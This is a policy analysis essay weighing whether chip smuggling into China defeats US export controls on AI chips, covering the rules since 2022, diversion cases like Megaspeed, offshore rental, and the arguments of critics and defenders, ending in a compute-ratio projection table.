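# Does smuggling make AI chip export controls futile?

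## The controls, the routes around them, and what "futile" means

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time it has refused them by default. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. Smugglers have still moved hundreds of thousands of controlled chips into China. Some critics conclude that the controls achieve nothing. Defenders answer that, despite smuggling, the controls raise prices, delay purchases and limit how much AI Chinese companies can build and run.

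### Why AI takes so many chips

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

Training is the computation that produces a model. Chips process an enormous amount of text and other data in batches, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little after each one. One chip would need many centuries to train the largest models, so developers split the job across a cluster, which is a group of thousands of chips linked by a fast network. The network matters nearly as much as the chips, because the chips must keep exchanging partial results and sit idle when the exchange is slow.

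Inference means running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. A single answer may need only a handful of chips, but a popular service needs many more because it handles many requests at once. These chips don't all have to be in one cluster, so scattered stocks are more useful for inference than for training.

Demand for both has grown quickly. The compute (the amount of calculation) used to train the leading models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. At that rate, a stock of chips just large enough for a leading training run one year covers about a fifth of a leading run the next. The institute also expects inference to take up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026.

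Chips differ a lot in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that compares each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of one Nvidia H100. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, lists 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips as 126 H100e, and its figures for the newer B200 imply about 2.5 H100e each. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 even though its larger, faster memory makes it better at inference.

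### The rules from 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, BIS added advanced AI chips and computers containing them to its control list (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, BIS, 2022). The same package restricted the equipment that Chinese factories would need to make such chips themselves. Whether a chip was controlled initially depended on both its speed and the bandwidth of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions with slower links.

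BIS closed that gap a year later. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced rules that dropped link speed from the test and required a licence for any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly performance per unit of chip area. BIS also began to require a licence for sales of controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary. It extended licensing to more countries after reports that buyers were routing chips through them. Exporters later asked whether the headquarters requirement still held, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that it had applied since November 2023.

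Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fall under the new thresholds. China imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US government told Nvidia on April 9, 2025 that the H20 also needed a licence. Washington lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself. The black market seemed to slow when the American ban ended, but Epoch AI could not tell whether it picked up again after Beijing's restrictions.

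The largest loosening was for the H200. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would permit its sale to China, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. For chips up to about the H200's level, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. An exporter must certify, among other things, that the sales will not delay American orders and that the Chinese buyer screens who can use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the shipments. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips, such as the B200, stayed under the presumption of denial.

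The Institute for Progress estimated that the cap could allow between 787,000 and one million H200s, and that the upper figure would give Chinese labs about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that "very few" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, and stopped. On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this family to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

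The same article cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That is hard to reconcile with the sales figure, since $2.4 billion buys only roughly 90,000 chips at the reported price of about $27,000 each. Either most of the stored chips had not yet counted as sales or one of the numbers is wrong. Still, it seems clear that by autumn 2026 Beijing was holding back a large number of chips that Washington had been willing to license, so it would be a mistake to count them as compute that American controls denied to China.

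### Where Chinese AI companies get compute

Chinese companies draw on four sources of compute, and only one of them is smuggling.

| Source | Where the chips are | Position under US law in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | China | Lawful, for chips below the thresholds or under a licence |
| Domestic chips | China | Purchase by Chinese firms largely outside US control; BIS restricts the tools and foreign factories behind the chips |
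| Offshore rental | Data centres outside China | Generally lawful until November 2026; large-scale arrangements now need a licence |
| Smuggling | China | Unlawful |

Legal imports include the chips Nvidia sold before the rules covered them, so a Chinese data centre can lawfully hold a model that nobody could export today. Domestic chips include some that Chinese firms designed but had made in factories abroad. BIS requires those factories to get a licence before they send chips to Chinese firms on its restricted list. In 2023 it also gave them a list of warning signs for spotting restricted designs from customers who hide where the work comes from. A Chinese-designed chip that got past those checks would still have been supplied in breach of US law.

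Offshore rental, or remote access, means that a Chinese company uses chips in a data centre outside China over the internet. For years its legality depended mostly on who owned the chips. From late 2023, a Chinese-owned firm needed a licence to put Nvidia's best chips in a data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent time on identical chips there from a Malaysian or American owner, provided that it was not on a sanctions list and did not put them to a prohibited use. BIS moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals as "significant but contestable".

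Rental and smuggling both give Chinese firms the use of chips they could not lawfully buy, but a rented chip never enters China. Its owner or a change in the rules can cut off the customer's access, while a smuggled chip stays in China. Epoch AI therefore leaves rental out of its smuggling estimate, whose central figure would be about a third of all the compute in China at the end of 2025.

### How a chip gets to China

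Most AI chips reach customers inside servers. Nvidia sells chips to server builders such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus, which install them alongside memory, cooling and networking equipment. The builders sell the servers to cloud companies and large firms, sometimes through resellers. Every sale up to this point may be lawful, and every company involved may be honest.

Diversion is the step at which chips leave that lawful chain. Typically a front company outside China orders servers as though for its own use, then passes them to brokers, who arrange shipment to the mainland. In the largest American criminal case so far, prosecutors allege that employees of a server builder took part, directing $2.5 billion worth of servers to one such company. The charge illustrates why good intentions at the top of a manufacturer do little to prevent diversion, since the chip designer may know its direct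 customer well but know very little about that customer's customer.

After the hardware is diverted, brokers and dealers in China resell it to the companies that will run it. Epoch AI guesses that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such middlemen, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%. In the remaining cases, the final user arranges the purchase itself, usually through a shell company.

The trade is legal inside China, so dealers can look for customers fairly openly. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 of them on online marketplaces. American investigators can go after an exporter in California and, with a friendly government's help, a broker in Singapore, but they can't expect Chinese police to raid a shop in Shenzhen for legal sales. Nearly all enforcement therefore has to happen before the chips enter China.

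### What officials want the controls to do

Whether smuggling defeats the controls depends on what they are for, and officials have given more than one answer.

The first aim was military. BIS said in October 2022 that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, who then ran the agency, spoke of keeping sensitive technology away from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". But according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), BIS also tied the rules to a broader aim at a public briefing six days after they came out. That aim, which national security adviser Jake Sullivan had stated in September, was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

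Smuggling affects these aims differently. Even a small amount may defeat the aim of keeping good chips out of Chinese weapons laboratories. One dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and a laboratory that needs only that many can probably get them however hard American investigators work. If the aim is to preserve an American lead, a few hundred or even a few thousand smuggled chips barely matter, because the largest American developers own hundreds of thousands.

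Under President Trump, officials have continued to invoke American leadership even as the policy has changed. BIS justified the January 2026 rule by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and presented the conditions on H200 sales as a way to ensure that the buyer's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. Kessler argued in a BIS statement that selling the H200 under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The same agency has therefore defended both refusing to sell chips and selling them as ways to serve American leadership. BIS (2026) then described the November rule on remote access as a way to stop Chinese firms from getting around the existing limits. Officials did not say in any of these statements how much compute China could have before the policy would count as a failure, so critics and defenders can each choose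 their own threshold.

### Three different complaints

People who dislike the controls tend to make several complaints in one breath. It helps to take them apart, because each needs different evidence.

Calling the controls futile can mean that smuggling leaves them with no effect, or with no effect that matters for their purpose. A critic making the first claim must show that Chinese companies get about as much compute, about as soon and at about the same cost, as they would have without any controls. A critic making the second need only name a purpose and argue that the remaining shortage does not serve it.

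The natural measure here is the leakage rate, which is smuggled compute divided by the foreign compute that the controls would otherwise have denied China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smugglers bring in 500,000 H100e. If Chinese firms would have bought one million more H100e without controls, the leakage rate is 50%. If they would have bought five million more, it is 10%. Smuggling's share of the chips now in China therefore can't show whether the controls are futile. That share measures how far Chinese AI relies on smugglers, but it leaves out the chips that never arrived. Any estimate of those depends on a guess at what China would have bought without controls.

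A separate complaint is that the controls cost too much. When the US began requiring licences for H20 exports to China, NVIDIA (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments that it no longer had customers for. That August, Kress, then its finance chief, said that the company might sell up to $5 billion of H20s to China in a single quarter if political obstacles eased, and that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy (Fortune, 2025). The controls impose these costs whether or not they work, so someone can accept that they hold China back and still think they cost too much.

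The third complaint is that the controls backfire. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that shutting American firms out of China gives the market to Chinese chipmakers and speeds up the competition Washington fears. Evidence for this would come from the sales and quality of Chinese chips, and smuggling figures have little bearing on it.

The claim that the controls are futile is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they backfire. If smugglers gave Chinese companies all the Nvidia chips they wanted at ordinary prices, those companies would have much less reason to use weaker domestic ones. The claims could both be true if Beijing pushes its firms towards Chinese chips because it fears a future cut-off, even while current supply is plentiful. Its restrictions on H20 and H200 imports fit that explanation. But a critic who makes this argument has to grant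 that the American rules changed Chinese behaviour.

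## The case that smuggling makes the controls futile

No single writer makes the whole argument, but its parts appear in think-tank papers and trade reporting. The argument is that AI chips are easy to move because they are small, valuable and plentiful. Smugglers can expect to earn more than they lose by getting caught, partly because few officials are looking. Chinese demand therefore determines how many chips arrive, and the law changes only the route. The chips that arrive are enough for what China wants to do with them. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the last two.

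### Easy to move, and worth moving

Chips are easier to smuggle than the machines that make them, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an April 2025 paper by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Chipmaking machines are heavy, come in small lots and are hard to install and maintain, so controls on them have a chance of working, whereas chips are "produced by the millions and are small and easily concealed". For the same reason, the paper rejects the comparison with Cold War controls on the Soviet Union, which often covered bulky, slow-changing goods such as aircraft engines.

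Smugglers can obtain AI chips by buying them under false pretences, even when the chips are built into machines too large to hide. *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, raised the size of these machines as an objection in May 2025. Nvidia's flagship system held up to 72 chips and weighed nearly two tons. But in one case that CSIS describes, three men allegedly used false pretences to buy $390 million worth of servers from Dell and Supermicro, which then went to Malaysia. If the charges are right, the weight of the servers hardly mattered because the deception was in the paperwork. Such fraud does, however, leave more evidence than smuggling loose chips, including invoices, shipping records and a named first buyer.

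Smuggling AI chips is lucrative. In Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, which draws on a Financial Times investigation, Jowi Morales reports that a smuggler could make more than $100,000 on one eight-chip B200 server in mid-2025. Morales concludes that "smugglers will always find a way".

Whether the profit justifies the risk is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose smugglers gain G on a server that gets through and lose L on one that the authorities catch, where L covers the confiscated goods, the fine and whatever money value they put on a prison term. If the chance of getting caught is p, the trade pays as long as

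(1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G / (G + L).

If a smuggler gains $100,000 from each shipment that gets through and loses $1 million, an invented figure, on each one that is caught, smuggling pays unless the authorities catch more than about 9% of shipments. Doubling the loss lowers that threshold to just under 5%. Nobody can measure the share caught directly, because shipments that get through leave no case file.

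Penalties are rising, as CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* noted in September 2026, and pending bills could raise fines further. But the smugglers' profit is a more serious objection. If smuggling were easy as well as lucrative, more people would do it, and competition would shrink the margin until it barely covered freight. A margin of $100,000 suggests that something kept them out, probably the legal risk or the difficulty of finding a plausible front company. This is only one figure from one summer, when a sudden ban had just stirred up the black market, so it is limited evidence, but it hardly supports the view that the law makes no difference.

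### Thin enforcement

The CSIS writers say the cases they describe came to light "through happenstance", and infer that these cases are part of a larger trade. A year later, Chatham House's commentary *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) described a grey market "growing faster than the regulatory apparatus designed to contain it".

The best illustration is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. It denies wrongdoing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours tighter controls, recounts its history in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a December 2026 interview that draws partly on New York Times reporting. In late 2023, three weeks after BIS extended its rules to Chinese-headquartered firms everywhere, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore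 company. Four days later it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it finished the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese firm Alibaba, borrowed heavily and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The suppliers needed no licence because on paper their customer was Singaporean.

Washington was slow to act even once it had suspicions. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group, an American research firm, recount the press reports in their December 2026 note *Recursive Self-Denial*. The Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then waited months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its register of foreign firms that face special licensing requirements. It added the company on November 23, 2026, after the story had become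 a public scandal.

All of this is evidence that the government hardly tried to enforce the controls, but they are futile only if serious enforcement would also fail. According to Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026), the Commerce Department was putting more emphasis on enforcement by November 2026. McGuire points out that exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, so a new Megaspeed could no longer buy them just by being nominally Singaporean. There are also cheap measures left to try, such as the proposal in CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* that logistics firms report any consignment that fails to arrive on time. A critic can reply that a government that let the Megaspeed case sit for so long is unlikely to become good at enforcement. That may well be right, but it is a forecast about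 politics in Washington and is little evidence of what enforcement could achieve.

### Does demand set the volume?

Chatham House states the general view most strongly, arguing that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Its commentary compares chips with spyware, a business that brokers and resellers reportedly helped to grow despite export controls and trade bans.

The black market in 2025 gives this argument some support. Tom's Hardware reported that demand for smuggled B200s soared after Washington blocked legal sales of the H20, then eased when the government said it would license them.

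But black-market sales rise with demand for almost anything, including goods that the law makes scarce and expensive. The controls would have no effect only if smuggling kept growing until Chinese firms had as many chips as they would have bought legally at the legal price. The H20 episode shows that smugglers respond to a shortage, but not how much of the shortage they fill.

Goujon and Reynolds of Rhodium Group estimate that in 2027 the United States would have about six times the compute available to Chinese firms, and that robust enforcement could make it twelve times. Enforcement could not have that effect if demand determined how much compute Chinese firms obtained regardless of the law. However, the scenario assumes that enforcement succeeds, so it cannot prove that it would. It also combines action against smuggling with limits on offshore rental and an end to H200 licences, so the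 effect of curbing smuggling alone must be smaller.

### Enough for which purpose?

The last step in the argument, that the smuggled supply is enough, is the weakest, and none of these writers relies on smuggling alone to support it. The Chatham House commentary accepts that the controls appear to limit computing resources for Chinese companies, but argues that those companies have adapted. The CSIS writers expect Chinese firms to get by with their own "nearly as good" products.

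The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that studies internet policy, came closest to arguing that the remaining gap is harmless. In a May 2026 essay, it endorsed the view that chip control is futile and doubted that a six- or nine-month lead in semiconductors would decide a conflict between the United States and China. It also cited the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain more from spreading a new technology through their economies than from inventing it first.

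Ding's argument is in tension with the conclusion that the controls are futile. Spreading AI through an economy means running models for very many people and firms, which takes a lot of chips. If spreading AI is what matters, a chip shortage could hurt China more than it would in a race to build one leading model. A critic of the controls would have to add that small, efficient models will handle most tasks, as the Chatham House commentary suggests. The Internet Governance Project itself concedes that China has not worked around all its computing bottlenecks.

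### Three strengths of the claim

The most extreme version of the futility claim is that smuggling leaves the controls with no effect on the number of chips China gets. For that to be true, the leakage rate would have to be close to 100% and black-market prices close to lawful ones. None of the critics above defends this version. Even the pessimistic CSIS writers say the controls briefly set back China's semiconductor development.

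A more modest version of the argument is that China does have fewer chips, but the difference is too small to matter. To test this, critics of the controls have to say how much compute a given purpose takes before they look at the smuggling estimates. Otherwise, they could choose a figure that guarantees the claim holds.

The version that I would expect to last longest is that the effect fades as evasion adapts.

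Wessner (2026) takes roughly this position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Supporting it requires several years of figures that show the leakage rate rising or the black-market markup shrinking. A growing number of smuggled chips is not enough, because if smuggling doubles while the purchases that the controls block triple, the leakage rate falls by a third.

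Enforcement can adapt too, and delay may be useful. Goujon and Reynolds describe a camp, which includes the AI company Anthropic, that believes the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute to build AI that improves itself. If that is right, controls that work for a few years could have permanent results. If AI progress is more gradual, controls whose effect fades would achieve much less.

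### Two arguments that do not need smugglers

Critics often add that the controls speed up China's own chip industry, which would be a problem for Washington even without smuggling. The CSIS writers consider China's national drive for self-sufficiency a more important response to the controls than smuggling, and they point to Huawei's recovery after Washington cut it off from American technology in 2019. The Internet Governance Project cites figures showing that domestic suppliers' share of China's chipmaking equipment market rose from under 15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

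It is hard to say how much of China's chipmaking progress the controls caused, since Beijing had its own reasons to want a chip industry. Some of the apparent progress also depended on foreign factories. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get about two million chiplets (small dies that a packager joins into one processor) from TSMC in Taiwan, enough for about a million of its Ascend 910C chips, which use two each. The CSIS paper counts this as circumvention, but it also means that Huawei's output overstates what Chinese factories could make.

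The other argument is that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. The Chatham House commentary calls this "more critical" than smuggling in the long run, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap, competitive models. But American developers can use efficient methods too, on many more chips. Cheaper computation may also lead people to use more of it. Huang said in 2025 that DeepSeek's reasoning model, which works through many steps before it answers, had raised the amount of computing needed by "maybe 100 to 1000 times". He sells chips, so the figure may be exaggerated, but the need for computing does seem to have grown.

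### What Jensen Huang has said

Huang's statements are hard to use as support for the claim that smuggling makes the controls futile. On May 17, 2025, he told Bloomberg that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Within days, at the Computex trade fair in Taipei, he called export control "a failure".

The two statements are consistent, because by failure he meant that the controls had backfired and cost too much. In the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*, he says that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50%, that Chinese researchers would use their own second-best chips if they lacked Nvidia's, and that the controls had given local firms "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. He does not mention smuggling in that answer. By October he was putting Nvidia's share at zero, as Fortune (2025)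 reported. If he was right that there was no diversion and that Nvidia had no sales in China, the controls had kept new Nvidia chips out of the country almost completely. Both statements also suited Nvidia, since one supported selling more chips to China and the other weakened the case for closer checks on its customers.

Huang has since withdrawn the denial. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that, to his regret, he did believe smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside. This was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He had resigned as chief executive on November 12, but Nvidia announced on November 23 that its board had reinstated him.

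*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that when Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Huang on the earlier denials, he answered, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. The reported dates give this defense little support. By NPR's account, he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, before he told Bloomberg that there was no evidence of diversion. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) says he first became aware in 2025 that the company might be diverting chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, weeks after the Bloomberg interview, because its staff thought the company did not want them to look inside some boxes.

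Even now Huang has not argued that smuggling makes the controls pointless. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he called export compliance "essential to protecting national security", said that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and asked for industry and government to work on it together. He also did not say how many chips had been diverted, which McGuire considers the most important thing the hearings could have established.

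## The case that leaky controls still work

Most defenders of the controls agree with the critics that smuggling is widespread. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. He still wants Washington to "strengthen, not weaken" the controls, as he had argued a year earlier in *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*. The two camps disagree mainly about what to compare the present situation with.

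### Compared with open trade

Defenders of the controls compare them with open trade, whereas a critic who points to a Shenzhen dealer with banned servers in stock is comparing them with a ban that nobody evades. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that "no export control regime is 100% leakproof" and that the aim should be to make evasion costly, risky and small in scale. In the same article, James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) said the controls still work at today's level of smuggling because they impose "a large differential cost" on China's AI development. FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), the Washington advocacy group's readout of a briefing call, includes a similar test from Craig Singleton, a former American diplomat, who wants Congress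 to judge the controls by the friction they create for Beijing and the time they give the United States.

This standard is hard to apply because nobody has observed open trade in these chips since 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that legal sales could raise the compute China installs in 2027 by over 1,000% compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. But that baseline leaves out smuggled and rented chips, so the gap between open trade and leaky controls must be smaller.

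Beijing might also refuse to import everything on offer, as it did with the H200. In June, David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, suggested several reasons for that refusal in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (Feith, 2026). Some in Beijing may want to force Chinese labs onto Huawei chips, while others may be holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips through smuggling and rental. If the last explanation is right, China's lack of interest in the H200 is partly a result of the leaks, and is weak evidence of how many Blackwells China would import if it could.

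Open trade might also have left China with a weaker chip industry of its own, so critics say the controls backfired. Defenders reply that Beijing wanted such an industry anyway. Asia Society dates the push for self-sufficiency to 2014, and Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls to provoke it. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls created China's ambition, but a weaker one to the claim that they sped up that push, since a Chinese lab that cannot buy from Nvidia has an obvious reason to put up with Huawei's chips.

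### Higher cost

Once an ordinary purchase is illegal, a Chinese company that wants to own more compute can either pay a smuggler, whose price has to cover the legal risk and every middleman's cut, or use weaker chips. With weaker chips, it needs more chips, more power and larger data centres to reach the same performance, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2025). Either way, the same money buys less compute. If smugglers charged a hypothetical 50% above the lawful price, a company with a fixed chip budget would get a third fewer chips.

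Smuggling would defeat this mechanism if smugglers could supply large quantities at close to the lawful price. Large quantities alone would not be enough, because a company that gets every chip it wants at double the price still bears the higher cost. The mechanism would also fail if buyers hardly cared about price. FDD Action's briefers acknowledged that some Chinese labs depend on state subsidies. A government that cares enough about AI can cover the markup, in which case the controls would cost the Chinese state money without reducing anyone's compute. The extra electricity use may also be less of a burden than FDD implies, since Feith lists "enormous energy resources" among China's strengths.

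### Later access

Smuggling chips through front companies and third countries takes time, during which leading developers keep increasing the compute they use. If the compute used for leading training runs keeps growing about fivefold a year, a cluster that can just manage a leading run today will supply only about 45% of the compute needed for one six months from now. A lab that gets its chips half a year after its rivals would therefore need more than twice as many to match them.

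Smugglers could defeat the delay only by delivering each new generation of chips in bulk within weeks of its release. Even if they can't, delay achieves only so much. According to Sanders, pushing the frontier takes more and more compute, while reaching any given level of capability takes less and less. He expects China to remain a "fast follower" as long as the United States keeps its lead in compute. That is a good result for someone who wants American companies to stay ahead, but it offers little comfort to someone worried about a particular capability, such as help with designing weapons, because a follower gets there too. A lab that always gets its chips six months late also stays six months behind on hardware, and falls further back only if one of the other mechanisms is at work.

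### Smaller clusters

Training depends on how many chips a single developer can connect in one place, and a country can have many chips in total but no large cluster. Defenders of the controls expect smuggling to produce this pattern. A huge order from an unknown company attracts attention, so smugglers keep orders small, and the chips are of different models and reach different buyers at different times. FDD Action adds that the controls make clusters harder to "refresh" as well as to assemble, so smugglers have to repeat the job with every generation of chips.

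The number of chips needed to train a leading model is also rising. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. One reported smuggling order in 2024 was for $120 million of servers containing 2,400 H100s. Ten such orders for one customer would provide nearly as many chips as GPT-4 used, and faster ones, but a million chips would take more than 400 orders.

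To defeat this mechanism, a smuggler would have to buy on the scale of a cloud company and pass most of the chips to one developer. This is plausible. Grunewald and Tim Fist included a similar scheme in a model of chip smuggling published through CNAS. In their version, smugglers set up a real cloud provider abroad, order directly from server builders or chip companies, and divert part of the shipment. Megaspeed's purchases show that a little-known company can at least buy enough chips. Grunewald reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's auditors at first failed to find about 50,000 of them, though Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all.

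### Less inference

Inference can run on scattered chips, so the controls can limit it only by reducing the total number of chips. FDD Action's readout estimates that running one copy of Mythos, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic, takes 25 to 50 B200 chips at roughly $35,000 each, or about $0.9 million to $1.75 million of hardware. One copy can serve many users at once, but a thousand copies would still take 25,000 to 50,000 chips. A company short of chips has to run fewer copies or a smaller model, and either accept fewer customers or give them worse service.

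This looks like the hardest mechanism for smugglers to defeat. They would need to bring in nearly as many chips as Chinese firms would have bought openly, and keep doing so while demand for AI grows. A developer can stop buying for a while once it has enough chips for a training run, but running a popular service keeps requiring more chips.

However, China can get around an inference shortage without smugglers. Washington has allowed sales of the H20, whose memory bandwidth Feith considers useful for large-scale deployment. Small models may also be good enough for most work. Ryan Fedasiuk, who supports the controls and spoke on the same FDD Action call, guessed that a model small enough for local hardware could handle 70% to 80% of a desk worker's job. According to the readout, Chinese models' share of global AI usage also rose from about 1% in 2025 to about 30% in 2026. Chinese labs give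 many of these models away for others to run on chips outside China, so a shortage inside China does little to slow that spread.

### Does evasion prove that the controls matter?

Defenders of the controls often treat smuggling as evidence that the controls work. FDD Action argues that "if Beijing could buy openly, it would not need black markets". Feith told the Senate that Chinese firms' and brokers' efforts to smuggle chips are signs "of a policy that is biting".

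Smuggling does show that the ban is a real obstacle for some buyers. A company that pays a smuggler has accepted a higher price and more trouble rather than use the H20, Huawei's chips or offshore rental, at least for that purchase, so for that buyer the substitutes are worse. This refutes the claim that Chinese firms have no use for American chips.

The existence of smuggling doesn't show how much compute the controls deny China. Suppose that Chinese firms want a million banned chips. If smugglers deliver 100,000, the controls are working well, but if they deliver 950,000 at a small markup, the controls are nearly useless. Both cases involve a thriving black market, and the market is larger where the policy has failed. Smuggling would disappear if enforcement were perfect, but also if nobody wanted the chips. A defender who counts more smuggling as proof that the controls restrict supply,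 and less smuggling as proof that enforcement works, is treating every outcome as support for the controls.

A further problem is that Beijing has restricted imports of the H20 and H200, which Washington has been willing to license. A buyer who smuggles one in may therefore be avoiding Chinese officials as much as American ones. The inference is safer for Blackwell chips, which the United States still refuses to license.

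Feith's testimony contains better evidence of whether the controls work than the smuggling does. He says leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions. These complaints would be strange if smugglers were meeting demand. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win subsidies or looser rules, but they also have a reason to play it down to investors and customers.

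### Serious leaks that enforcement could fix

Between the two camps are people who think that smuggling does real damage and that the United States could stop most of it. Grunewald and Fist make this case most fully in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which contains their smuggling model. They concluded that smuggling probably "significantly undermines" American attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI. Their median estimate was that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, though the range ran from 1% to 40%. They expected the share to grow if Washington kept the H20 off the market.

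Grunewald and Fist were optimistic because the government had barely tried to enforce the controls. Three smuggling cases reported in the press had probably earned the smugglers about $140 million, more than double BIS's annual budget of $55 million for enforcing export controls. They proposed that exporters notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad, that Congress reward whistleblowers, and that chip designers add software that can show a chip is not in China. They also wanted Congress to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to the $313 million the White House had requested.

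Sanders goes further and says the United States could cut smuggling to "negligible levels" if it had the political will, but that is a big condition. Feith, a strong supporter of tighter controls, told senators that Commerce was on track in 2026 to add the fewest names to the Entity List in a decade. He also said that after Beijing threatened retaliation, the administration shelved a rule extending the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. Even when Washington does act, its rules can have obvious gaps. McGuire points out that they still allow AI chips to be sold without a license to Chinese firms inside the United States, including Aivres, an affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker and a primary supplier to Megaspeed.

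People who argue that leaky controls still work concede much of the futility claim, since they accept that the controls, as Washington has enforced them, have done much less than they should have.

### Buying time

The other intermediate view is that the controls work for a while. Wessner, who doubts that they can secure a lasting lead, wants to pair them with sustained investment in American innovation. Rasser accepts that China will not depend on Western technology forever and says "the question is what we do with that time". Sanders also thinks China will probably build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually.

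How long the time lasts depends less on smugglers than on Chinese factories. Rhodium Group projects the ratio of the compute installed in the United States to the compute available to Chinese firms in 2030, and the results differ a lot with the assumptions:

| American policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell China access to compute through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
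| Enforce strict limits on smuggling, rental and H200 sales | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

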